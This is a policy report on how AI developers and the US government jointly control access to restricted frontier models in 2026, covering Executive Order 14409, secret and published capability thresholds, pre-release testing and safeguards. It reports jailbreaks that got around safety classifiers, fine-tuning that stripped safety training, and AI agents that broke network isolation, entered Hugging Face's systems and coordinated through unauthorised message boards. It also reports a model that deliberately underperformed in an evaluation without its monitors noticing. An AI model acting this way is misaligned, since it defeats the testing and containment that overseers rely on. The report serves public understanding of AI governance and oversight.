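# Deploying a Restricted Frontier Model Together with a National Government

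## What it means for a developer and a government to deploy a restricted model together

In a joint deployment, the company that built an AI model holds and runs it, and a national government helps decide which outsiders may use it, when, and with what safeguards. These arrangements concern restricted frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models and which the developer or a government keeps from general release, either entirely or only in the version with the fewest safeguards.

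Almost all the practice dates from 2026 and comes from the United States, and most of it concerns models' ability to find flaws in software (vulnerabilities) and write code that uses them to break in (exploits). Hospital technicians can use a list of flaws to fix their systems, and criminals can use the same list to hold those systems to ransom. A model that can produce the list is useful or dangerous depending on who uses it, so the debate over these models has largely been about their users.

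A government can take part in deciding who gets access in many ways, from making a request to issuing an order. On 26 June 2026, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, offered its new model GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Two weeks earlier, the US Commerce Department had ordered OpenAI's rival Anthropic, the maker of Claude, to block foreign nationals from using two new models, and Anthropic needed the government's consent to bring the models back. OpenAI describes its own restriction as voluntary, but the two cases are more alike than that word suggests. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that a government can also order what a company offers voluntarily, and OpenAI made its offer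 after its competitor had received an order.

### Purchases, licences and staged releases

A government that only buys a model is a customer, like a bank or an airline. It can negotiate its own use of the model but has no say over anyone else's. In June 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks, gained full access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The US government's involvement went beyond this access, so it needs a new term.

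Licensing is the harder comparison. Under a licensing law, a company may not release its product without permission, a regulator applies published criteria, and an applicant who fails can usually appeal. Executive Order 14409, which set up the present US arrangement, expressly disclaims any such requirement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants something closer to licensing. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes his June proposal for mandatory testing and a legal power to block deployments. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, calls this "a DMV for AI", after the state motor-vehicle offices that Americans associate with queues. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he predicts that models would wait in line for approval while China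 adopted no such constraint.

Some critics think the United States already has a licensing regime. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls it a "backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, calls it an "informal" one. They are right about the effect, since a company that waits for officials to clear its customers is in the same position as a license applicant. If anything, the label is too generous, because the same critics complain that the arrangement lacks the published criteria and right of appeal that protect applicants under formal licensing.

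Developers have also staged releases on their own. In 2019 OpenAI released its text-generating model GPT-2 in successive versions and shared it with selected partners, to give people time to judge its effects. The 2026 order adds what RUSI calls a "preview before the preview", which goes to the government.

### Weights, hosted access and safeguards

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model answers a request. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, remove its protections and pass it on. Some developers publish their weights, as the Chinese company Alibaba does with its Qwen models, and they cannot recall the copies that others download.

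The models in this report are offered through hosted access, meaning that the weights stay on servers the developer or its cloud partners control and users send requests over the internet. The developer can therefore read traffic, refuse a request, close an account or switch the model off. On 12 June, Anthropic suspended the two models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Joint deployment depends on this control, which the developer would lose if someone stole a copy of the weights. Anthropic is now building computing systems that protect its weights better, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

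A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving dangerous help. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes several, used in layers because the company expects each to fail sometimes. Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests and reviews past use for patterns of abuse. It also runs safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block those they judge harmful. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Classifiers sometimes miss harmful requests and sometimes block innocent ones. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably innocent. This "safety margin" makes a disguised attack more likely to be blocked, but it also annoys programmers who have ordinary questions.

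A jailbreak is a technique for getting past these measures. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a single behaviour, which may be trivial or harmful, while a universal one unlocks a class of harmful behaviours. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 at the end of June, though it thinks making any model impervious to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. The two share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 has fewer so that vetted defenders can do work that the classifiers would otherwise block. The public version is therefore only as safe as its safeguards, because a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would give a user much of what Anthropic reserves for Glasswing partners. Officials' concerns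 about the general release of such a model are mostly about its safeguards.

### The parties, and the government's four roles

The developer wants revenue and does not want to be the company whose product took down a power grid. It may also want the government's favour, since RUSI notes that being a trusted partner can bring an advantage in procurement. Testing institutes want access early and deep enough to find problems before the public does. The American institute is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI by November 2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Intelligence and defence agencies want to use the capability themselves and keep it from adversaries. The Commerce Department has two roles, since it houses the testing centre and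 also issues export controls.

Approved users, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, can repair their own systems first, while others, including smaller firms, independent researchers and the general public, have to wait or use the guarded version. Other countries learned in June that they could lose access to a frontier model overnight. RUSI expects the episode to strengthen projects to build domestic models in Europe and Britain, and to push other countries towards models with published weights, many of them Chinese.

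A government can be a tester, a gatekeeper and a customer at the same time. It is a tester when CAISI researchers probe a model's safeguards, as they did with Fable 5. By Anthropic's own account, they found those safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government is a gatekeeper when it approves a customer list or orders a model withdrawn. It is a customer when its agencies use the model, and its interests can then conflict with the developer's, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons. DiMolfetta reported that CISA received Mythos Preview before the White House had set clear rules for using it.

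The government is also a possible victim, because federal networks run on the same flawed software as everyone else's. On 2 December the NSA (the National Security Agency, which gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects classified networks), CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement after AI companies disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on the same day the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. The two messages are compatible, but the second is much more urgent.

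These roles conflict. A possible victim of attacks wants every flaw fixed quickly, but a spy agency may prefer that a flaw in a foreign network stay open. The NSA is a spy agency, and it also decides which models fall under Executive Order 14409. Because the benchmarking is classified, outsiders cannot tell whether the conflict has ever affected a decision. The tester's independence is also in doubt. According to AP, the White House recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices, and the centre has stopped publishing its research. Some critics fear that officials could mute its findings, while others hope that the connection will bring it money and attention.

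### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, and the White House published its text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Half of the order concerns defence. Agencies must harden federal systems, set up a clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws, and help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI security tools. The other half concerns the release of models. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, determines which models have cyber capabilities high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with the government. The public may wait longer than 30 days because the period comes before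 release to those partners, although press accounts often describe it as running up to public release. The order creates no right enforceable in court, and it states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

### Events from April to December 2026

- April: Anthropic gives Mythos Preview, a model adept at finding software flaws, only to selected organisations.
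- 2 June: Trump signs Executive Order 14409; on the same day, RUSI notes, Anthropic announces wider access to Mythos.
- 9 June: Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners.
- 12 June: The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switches them off for all users.
- 26 June: OpenAI starts its restricted preview of GPT-5.6; hours later Anthropic announces that it may restore Mythos 5 to a limited group.
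- 30 June: The government lifts its controls, and Fable 5 returns the next day.
- August: The White House completes the voluntary testing framework but does not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.
- 20 September to 1 October: OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models after one breaks through its network isolation, as unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) relates.
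- 29 September: Trump and the leaders of six technology companies sign a voluntary accord on controls and audits; Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) explains that a separate order has agencies write "Super Intelligence" for "artificial intelligence".
- 4 October: Trump announces a task force on AI, the subject of CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.
- 24 November: Axios reports, in unwire.hk's summary, that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt whether the companies can safely release their strongest internal models.
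- 30 November: Anthropic says that it has paused the general release of new frontier models.
- 2 December: Three US cyber agencies issue their joint statement on cryptography.
- 3 December: Officials and the accord's signatories set deadlines, including an external auditor by 31 December and minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

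Sources disagree about what the six weeks in Anthropic's November pause refer to. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, says they apply to the release. Scripps News and The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* say they apply to the early training of the next model. That reading fits better with Johnson's own quotes from Amodei, which tie the release pause to better misuse classifiers and give no date. Either way, Anthropic made the decision alone, so the pause is not joint deployment. Amodei would like the government to share in such decisions, and suggests that Congress give CAISSI the power to determine when a pause is warranted. The administration has leaned the other way. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that when the administration presented the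 September accord, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

### What wider access gains, and who pays for it

Every additional defender with a strong model can look for flaws in systems that the first partners never examine. This matters most for the hospitals and small utilities that the order mentions, which are unlikely to be among the first partners. Wider release also serves the many people who want the model for ordinary programming, and it earns the developer money.

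Each new account also gives attackers another chance to misuse the model, through a false identity or a jailbreak. The damage falls mostly on third parties, such as a hospital's patients, who had no part in the decision to release it. A developer that collects the revenue and bears only part of the damage has a reason to release too widely, which is the best argument for giving a government a say. But officials have a reason to restrict too much. Everyone will know if an attack follows a release they approved, but probably nobody will blame the restriction if a small water company is broken into because it couldn't get the model that would have found the vulnerability.

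How much a restriction improves safety depends on how far the model is ahead of the alternatives. Anthropic reports that in the June case, several less capable models could find the same flaws that had alarmed the government. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep those flaws from attackers, though the test is Anthropic's own, and Anthropic has the most to gain from that result. When a model is ahead, the lead is short. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By the same measure, the order's 30 days are a real disadvantage for a developer and a useful head start for defenders, if the defenders use the time to patch.

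## How a model comes to count as too sensitive for open release

Whether a model is too sensitive for open release depends on what harm someone could do with it that they could not do with the tools already available. A list of flaws that any free scanner could produce adds no danger, however capable the model that wrote it.

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets rules for handling dangerous capabilities, OpenAI tracks a capability if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, if tests can measure it, if the harm would be immediate or irreparable, and if the harm is "net new". Harm is net new if people could not cause it with existing tools at the same scale, for the same cost or with as little skill. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A ransomware attack on one hospital falls far below that threshold,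 although OpenAI has other safeguards for smaller harms.

Whether a model counts as too sensitive depends heavily on which existing tools it is compared with. OpenAI suggests using the tools available in 2021, which means a model can stay sensitive long after equally good ones are free to download. If the baseline moves instead, each release makes the next look harmless, because the second developer can truthfully claim that its model adds little to the first developer's. OpenAI keeps the 2021 baseline but may relax its safeguards if it confirms that a competitor has released an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. It must then publicly acknowledge the change, stay more protective than the competitor and not meaningfully raise the overall risk. In June, Anthropic defended Fable 5 by arguing that weaker models could find the same flaws, an argument that works only with a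 moving baseline.

A model's sensitivity depends on its safeguards as well as its raw capability. Fable 5 has the same raw capability as Mythos 5, but a stranger with a Fable 5 account can do much less damage as long as the safeguards hold. OpenAI therefore assesses capability and safeguards separately. It first measures capability on a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best settings and supporting software, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. Then it judges whether the safeguards reduce the resulting risk enough. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is an even less direct indicator of danger than raw capability, since it measures what went into the model rather than what the model can do.

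### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's framework has two levels for cyber capability, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks that now limit hacking, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits (which use flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development.

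OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical 25 days after announcing that it might be. On 7 August, after a few days of internal tests, the company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had rated all its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. "Cannot rule out" is a sensible trigger because it lets a company act before it has proof, and OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. By 18 August, OpenAI had "preliminary evidence", according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It designated Astra as Critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

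Two days later OpenAI released Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) calls "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". So a Critical rating does not keep a model from the public. OpenAI did hold back the most advanced cyber work, opening it first to a small group of testers, with its Daybreak Blue programme for defenders to follow. In practice OpenAI treated Astra as fit for release with safeguards but too sensitive without them, much as Anthropic had done with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

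The 2025 framework called for a halt to further development at the Critical level until OpenAI had specified safeguards and security controls adequate for such a model. But OpenAI's pauses were partial. It stopped some frontier training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation in July. It held back its largest training run until 28 August and continued smaller work under tighter controls. Meanwhile, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), it was preparing another version of the framework. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the rules before any model became Critical, so the revision isn't suspicious in itself, but the company was revising the rules in the same weeks in which it was grading a model against them.

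The main weakness of a developer's own threshold is that the developer has both room to interpret it and a financial reason to grade low. Anyone can read OpenAI's definitions and roughly predict the result, which isn't possible with the government's benchmark. But an internal advisory group weighs the evidence as a whole, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and words like "many" and "well-protected" leave them plenty of discretion. The company also loses money on every week of delay. OpenAI deserves credit for rating Astra Critical anyway, at some cost to itself, though the rating is also good publicity for the model's capabilities.

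The definitions also leave gaps. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the High level for depending on "automating" attacks, since a model might make human hackers far more effective before it automates anything. The piece also says the Critical level sounds extremely high.

### The test results behind the 2026 designations

Much of the outside evidence on the spring's models comes from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models, often before release. One of its tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full control, which would take a human expert many hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, and in 6 of 10 in a later test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of the institute's multi-step attacks, according to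 Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and the institute took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models. If the institute is right, withholding one company's model from the public gives much less protection unless the other company does the same.

An attacker whose model succeeds in three runs out of ten can keep trying. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Real attempts are not independent, because a failed one may alert the defenders, so the chance would be lower against a monitored network. Ten runs is also too small a sample to rank the two models, since the difference between 3 and 6 successes could easily be luck.

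The evidence on Astra is mostly OpenAI's own. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra took control of the program much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and with far less output. During the test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

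Experts then directed Astra to attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built a chain of exploits that escaped the sandbox (the sealed area where a browser runs untrusted code) and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control of the system.

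These results do not quite match the definition. The Critical level requires "many" systems and no human intervention, while OpenAI's public account describes one browser and one operating system, in assessments led by experts. However, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research, telling reporters that Astra could do this "across many well-protected systems". Extrapolating from two systems to many is reasonable and cautious, but outsiders have to take it largely on trust.

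The security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems (38%), against 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. This supports OpenAI's claim of a big jump between the two models. It can't show that Astra crossed the Critical line, because nobody has published a score on this test that corresponds to Critical.

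### The NSA's classified benchmark

Section 3(a) of Executive Order 14409 adds a government judgement to the developer's. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, and they set the threshold for a covered frontier model. Before designating a model, the NSA director must consult officials including the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The order concerns only cyber capability, so a model would not be covered for helping beginners make biological weapons. OpenAI's framework does have separate thresholds for biology.

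Developers can ask the government whether a model meets the threshold, but they cannot work out the answer themselves. Under the White House text, they may ask while the model is still in development, and officials share their assessments "as appropriate". The law firm Ropes & Gray warns its clients that they may not know in advance whether a model qualifies, and adds that the criteria will not go through the public comment that usually accompanies federal standards. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) points out that even inside a participating company, staff without a security clearance may never learn what the threshold is.

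Reports also leave the framework's scope unclear. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start to use it. The list of covered models was still unknown in October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). According to a Politico report cited in Semafor's *View*, only American developers' top products would face vetting, and cheaper software would be exempt. But in late August a senior NSA official said that the agency wanted access to "all" models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If the agency got that access, the threshold would determine only which models go to trusted partners first, not which ones the agency sees. OpenAI's August and September announcements did not mention whether the NSA had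 designated Astra.

One big advantage of secret tests is that developers can't train a model to pass them, or to fail them just narrowly enough. A developer that wants to avoid the designation can still decline to take part, because the framework is voluntary. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without its monitors noticing when researchers pushed it to. A model that did this unprompted could defeat any capability test, secret or public. Officials could also move the threshold for a company they like, and no outsider would be able to tell.

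A policy proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* focuses on honest mistakes. The NSA helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no independent expert can catch an error. Wrongly designating a model delays its developer by weeks without improving security, while missing a dangerous model lets it reach the market without the precautions it needs. Under the proposal, federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would run the tests and report whether a model exceeds the threshold, falls short of it or remains undetermined. The NSA director would keep the final decision. By the proposal's estimate, this would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year. The tests would probably catch measurement errors, but they would do much less about a badly placed threshold, since the same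 agencies would still set it.

A benchmark also misses whatever its designers left out. The AI discoveries that led three US agencies to issue their December statement concerned cryptography, and breaking a cipher is a different skill from finding a bug in a browser. It is not public whether the classified tests cover cryptography. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies expect such capabilities to spread widely, including to criminals. The agencies too, then, seem to see restriction as a way to buy time.

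### Compute thresholds

A published threshold, usually an amount of training compute, avoids most of these problems but creates others. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In the United States the figure has been 10²⁶. President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used it to decide which models developers had to report. It also appears in California's SB 1047 and in a 2026 federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore exceed the EU threshold but not the American one.

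Training computation is an attractive measure because a developer can predict it before training begins. A common approximation is six times the number of weights in the model times the number of words and word fragments (tokens) in its training text. A model with one trillion weights that trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 10²⁶, operations. The developer knows both quantities when it plans the budget, and an auditor can check them against the computing bills.

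But the same predictability makes the compute threshold easy to game. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) lists the ways around it. A developer can plan its training to stay just below the threshold. It can also change a model's capabilities after the main training run, using methods that add very little compute, such as further training on selected examples. Even without gaming, the threshold becomes less effective as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given level of skill halves every year, then in four years a developer could match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today with about 6 × 10²⁴, which is below even the European threshold.

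The compute threshold also covers harmless models, such as an enormous one with no hacking ability, and misses a small model that specialises in exploits. De Mooy treats compute as a way for officials to choose which models to test for dangerous capabilities. Toh and Jain (2026) similarly argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that high compute can justify a minimum level of control, but low compute should not exempt a model whose test results are alarming. This seems right. The threshold is a poor definition of sensitivity, but exceeding it is a reason for testing that is easy to establish and hard to dispute.

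### Fine-tuned models, groups of models and open weights

All of these methods assess a model at one moment, but developers or users can change it later by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Toh and Jain collect experiments in which researchers used fine-tuning to remove safety training. In one, Lermen and colleagues did this to a 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. Such tampering removes the protection, but it reveals nothing new about the model's skill if the developer has already tested a version that doesn't refuse, as OpenAI tries to do.

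Fine-tuning that adds skill is harder to deal with. Someone could take a mediocre model and train it on thousands of worked exploits. The extra compute would be tiny compared with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the executive order has no procedure for re-examining a model after release. OpenAI requires a new assessment when it opens a model to fine-tuning or releases its weights, if the change makes the old assessment unreliable. It treats any single test as a lower limit on what a model can do. For a model whose weights will be public, it also proposes to do the fine-tuning itself as part of the test. Assessments should be based on the most dangerous version that a competent stranger could make with modest resources. On a hosted service, the provider can at least notice a customer's suspicious fine-tuning and stop it.

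Several weaker models working together could also be sensitive, even if none of them is on its own. One might search for flaws, another write exploits and a third check the results. De Mooy argues that review should extend to the whole arrangement, including which models call on which others and what tools and data they can reach. The Hugging Face break-in shows why she might be right. Hundreds of OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated coordinated through unauthorised message boards, and Astra, the only model OpenAI has designated as Critical, was not involved. OpenAI's framework covers "agentic" systems, which act with some independence, if they substantially advance what AI can do, but it cannot cover a system that a customer assembles from four companies' products. Nobody else currently assesses such systems either.

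*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the US framework exempts American models with published weights. If sensitivity means added danger, this is backwards. A model with published weights is more dangerous than an equally capable model without them, because its developer loses control of it on release.

The exemption has some merit. Open models have generally been less capable than the best closed ones, and researchers and small companies depend on them. A US government report in 2024 concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open models, although, as Toh and Jain note, it also recommended that the government build its capacity to monitor them and act. American developers could also complain that Chinese competitors, who are unlikely to show their models to the NSA, would face no such review. But these are arguments against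 a ban, and the framework offers only an early look. That look is most useful when the release is irreversible, because defenders would get a few weeks to patch their systems before everyone had a copy.

The exemption could also undermine the rest of the framework. Restricting a model loses most of its purpose once an open model matches it, and a government that exempts open models loses an obvious way to learn when that is about to happen.

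### Should the threshold be secret?

The case for keeping the NSA's benchmark secret concerns both defence and attack. Hickok, a critic of the order, acknowledges that an adversary who could study the benchmark might work out which exploits the agency can and can't detect. A list of the capabilities that worry the NSA would also show which ones it would like to have. Semafor's columnist argues that the framework's real purpose is to give the government a head start on what is coming, which is valuable for both offensive and defensive operations, and that any government would want to keep such things private.

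De Mooy replies that the government has handled this before. For decades, export rules have publicly stated how long an encryption key or how powerful a computer could be before controls applied, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. This let companies know their obligations without showing adversaries how the government tested.

The comparison is imperfect because anyone can check the length of an encryption key, whereas skill at hacking has no standard unit. A public threshold would have to be either a score on a known test, which developers could train for, or a description in words, which people could argue about. A description would still be much better than nothing. OpenAI has published its definition of Critical, and it is hard to see what a foreign intelligence service learned from it about American defences. The NSA could publish a definition at the same level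 of detail, along with the kind of evidence it requires, and keep the test problems and passing scores secret. A developer would then know roughly where its next model stood but could not train the model to the test.

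## What governments test before release, and what the tests can show

Pre-release government access lets government staff use a model before other outside users receive it. Officials may want this access to measure what the model can do, to check whether its safeguards hold, or to find and fix flaws in the state's own systems before attackers have the model.

Each purpose needs a different setup. To measure capability, testers want the safety classifiers off, since they can't learn anything about the model's skill from a blocked request. To test safeguards, they need the classifiers on, exactly as customers will get them. Defenders want few safeguards and also have to show the model real government code, which testers never need to do.

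The purposes can also lead to opposite conclusions about release. Suppose testers decide after a week that a model's safeguards are excellent, but colleagues using the model without those safeguards have found two hundred flaws in federal software and need two months to patch them. The testers don't object to release, but their colleagues want it delayed until the flaws are patched. An intelligence officer who has used the model to find a way into a foreign network might want it delayed indefinitely. If officials then ask for a delay, the developer can't tell whether they are worried about the model's safety or want to keep using it before others can.

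Executive Order 14409 does not separate these purposes, since it provides for "access" without specifying what the access is for. If anything, the wording leans towards use, because developers are to give the government a model before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which makes the government one of the partners. In May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) cited a Times report that some officials wanted first access to new models without any power to block their release. Wanting access on those terms makes more sense for a customer than for an inspector.

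Defence does not always require access. Before the December statement on cryptography, developers told the agencies what they had found, and the two sides assessed the danger together, according to The Paypers.

### The 30-day process

The White House published the order but not the framework that agencies built on it, which contains most of the detail. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials went through the framework on 4 August with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Most of what the public knows about it comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of the same day, which relies on people briefed on the meetings. Even the companies may not know the details exactly. They had commented on a draft, but officials did not let them scan or photograph the final version, according to Axios' *Scoop*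 (2026) of 9 September.

| Step | In the published order | In press reports of the August framework |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A developer may ask whether a model still in development counts as covered | Officials encourage companies to submit models as close to release as possible |
| Designation | The NSA director decides, after consulting other officials | Only closed models qualify |
| Access | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Models sit in high-security environments, with detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
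| Protection | Terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure | Government and company agree on security terms |
| Review | No named reviewer | Officials from several parts of the administration take part |
| Finding | No report required at the end | No details |

The preference for nearly finished models makes sense for testing safeguards, because testers see roughly what the public will get. But if they find a problem a month before launch, the developer has little time to fix it.

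The order sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum, so a developer could give officials a model on Friday and its partners the same model on Monday and still comply with the wording. Earlier drafts reportedly set the period at 90 days. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the cut as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation.

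The limit on employees' access is puzzling. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) points out that it could apply to the company's own staff. If so, the people who would have to fix any flaws testers found in the safeguards might lose access during the review. A limit on government employees would make more sense, because it would be an ordinary precaution against insider theft and misuse.

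Access logs would also help, provided that someone outside an official's agency can read them to check whether the official used the model for something other than testing. The order also refers to terms on "use". Such a term could stop an agency that receives a model for testing from using it against a foreign network, but the order leaves the parties to write it.

The order doesn't require any official to write a report or tell the developer what the tests found. The only finding it provides for is the NSA director's decision that a model is covered, which comes before the access begins. De Mooy argues that a proper governance process has "legible outcomes", and by that standard this one has none. The developer can formally release the model whatever the testers think, but according to a source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework relies in practice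 on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

Officials reviewed models before the framework existed. Forlini notes that the government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 debuted in July, and that Google gave the government early access to a cyber model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, the same month.

### CAISI, the NSA and UK AISI

CAISI has tested models for safety since the Biden administration, but the order does not mention it. CAISI is involved only through its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose director is one of the officials the agencies must consult. In May, the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that CAISI had to take down its announcement shortly afterwards, while the White House worked out the order. CAISI also lacks a permanent leader.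 AP reports that one director lost the job within days of being hired in April and that the next resigned after a few months.

The NSA has the strongest formal position, since its director designates the models. It also knows more about real attacks than a civilian testing centre could. But its results stay secret, and DiMolfetta noted that its deputy director did not name the companies taking part when he described the agency's role in August.

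UK AISI has no authority over American releases, but developers have treated it as a trusted tester and let it switch off their cyber classifiers. It publishes much of what it finds, including its own mistakes. For anyone outside the American government, it has been the most informative of these testers.

All these bodies depend on developers' cooperation. On 30 June, the day the government lifted its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic made four commitments about how it would cooperate in future:

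- **Access and evaluation.** When a model materially advances the frontier in an area relevant to national security, designated government partners get early access to the model and its safeguards. They can test both before broad release, with Anthropic staff working alongside them.
- **Information about safeguards.** Anthropic will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the safeguards it builds in response for independent testing. It will also provide its threat reports before publication and take part in the order's clearinghouse for software flaws.
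- **Joint research.** Anthropic will set up teams for shared government priorities and give the government a significant amount of computing power for testing and research.
- **A common standard.** It will work with the government and competitors on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation across the industry.

These commitments go further in some respects than the order, which does not mention safeguards or what happens after a jailbreak. The offer of computing power is also valuable to a centre with CAISI's budget, although using the developer's computers makes a tester a little less independent. But Anthropic decides which models "materially advance" the frontier, names no minimum period, and does not promise to hold a release if the testers object. It also made the offer when it badly needed the government's goodwill.

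### What the tests have found

CAISI's verdict on Fable 5 is very favourable, but the published evidence behind it is thin. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards. Expert researchers also red-teamed the model (deliberately attacked it to find weaknesses) and found no universal jailbreak. But Anthropic's account of the redeployment contains no figures for how many people tried before launch or for how long, so the result could reflect thousands of hours of expert work or attempts by only a few people.

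Anthropic says CAISI praised both the original safeguards and the improved ones. The praise for the originals is surprising because Amazon researchers had found a way around them, and the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, had forced the model off the market as a result. Anthropic does not say whether CAISI reached its view before or after the department acted. Either way, the department and its own testers disagreed, and a good test result did not settle whether the model could stay on sale.

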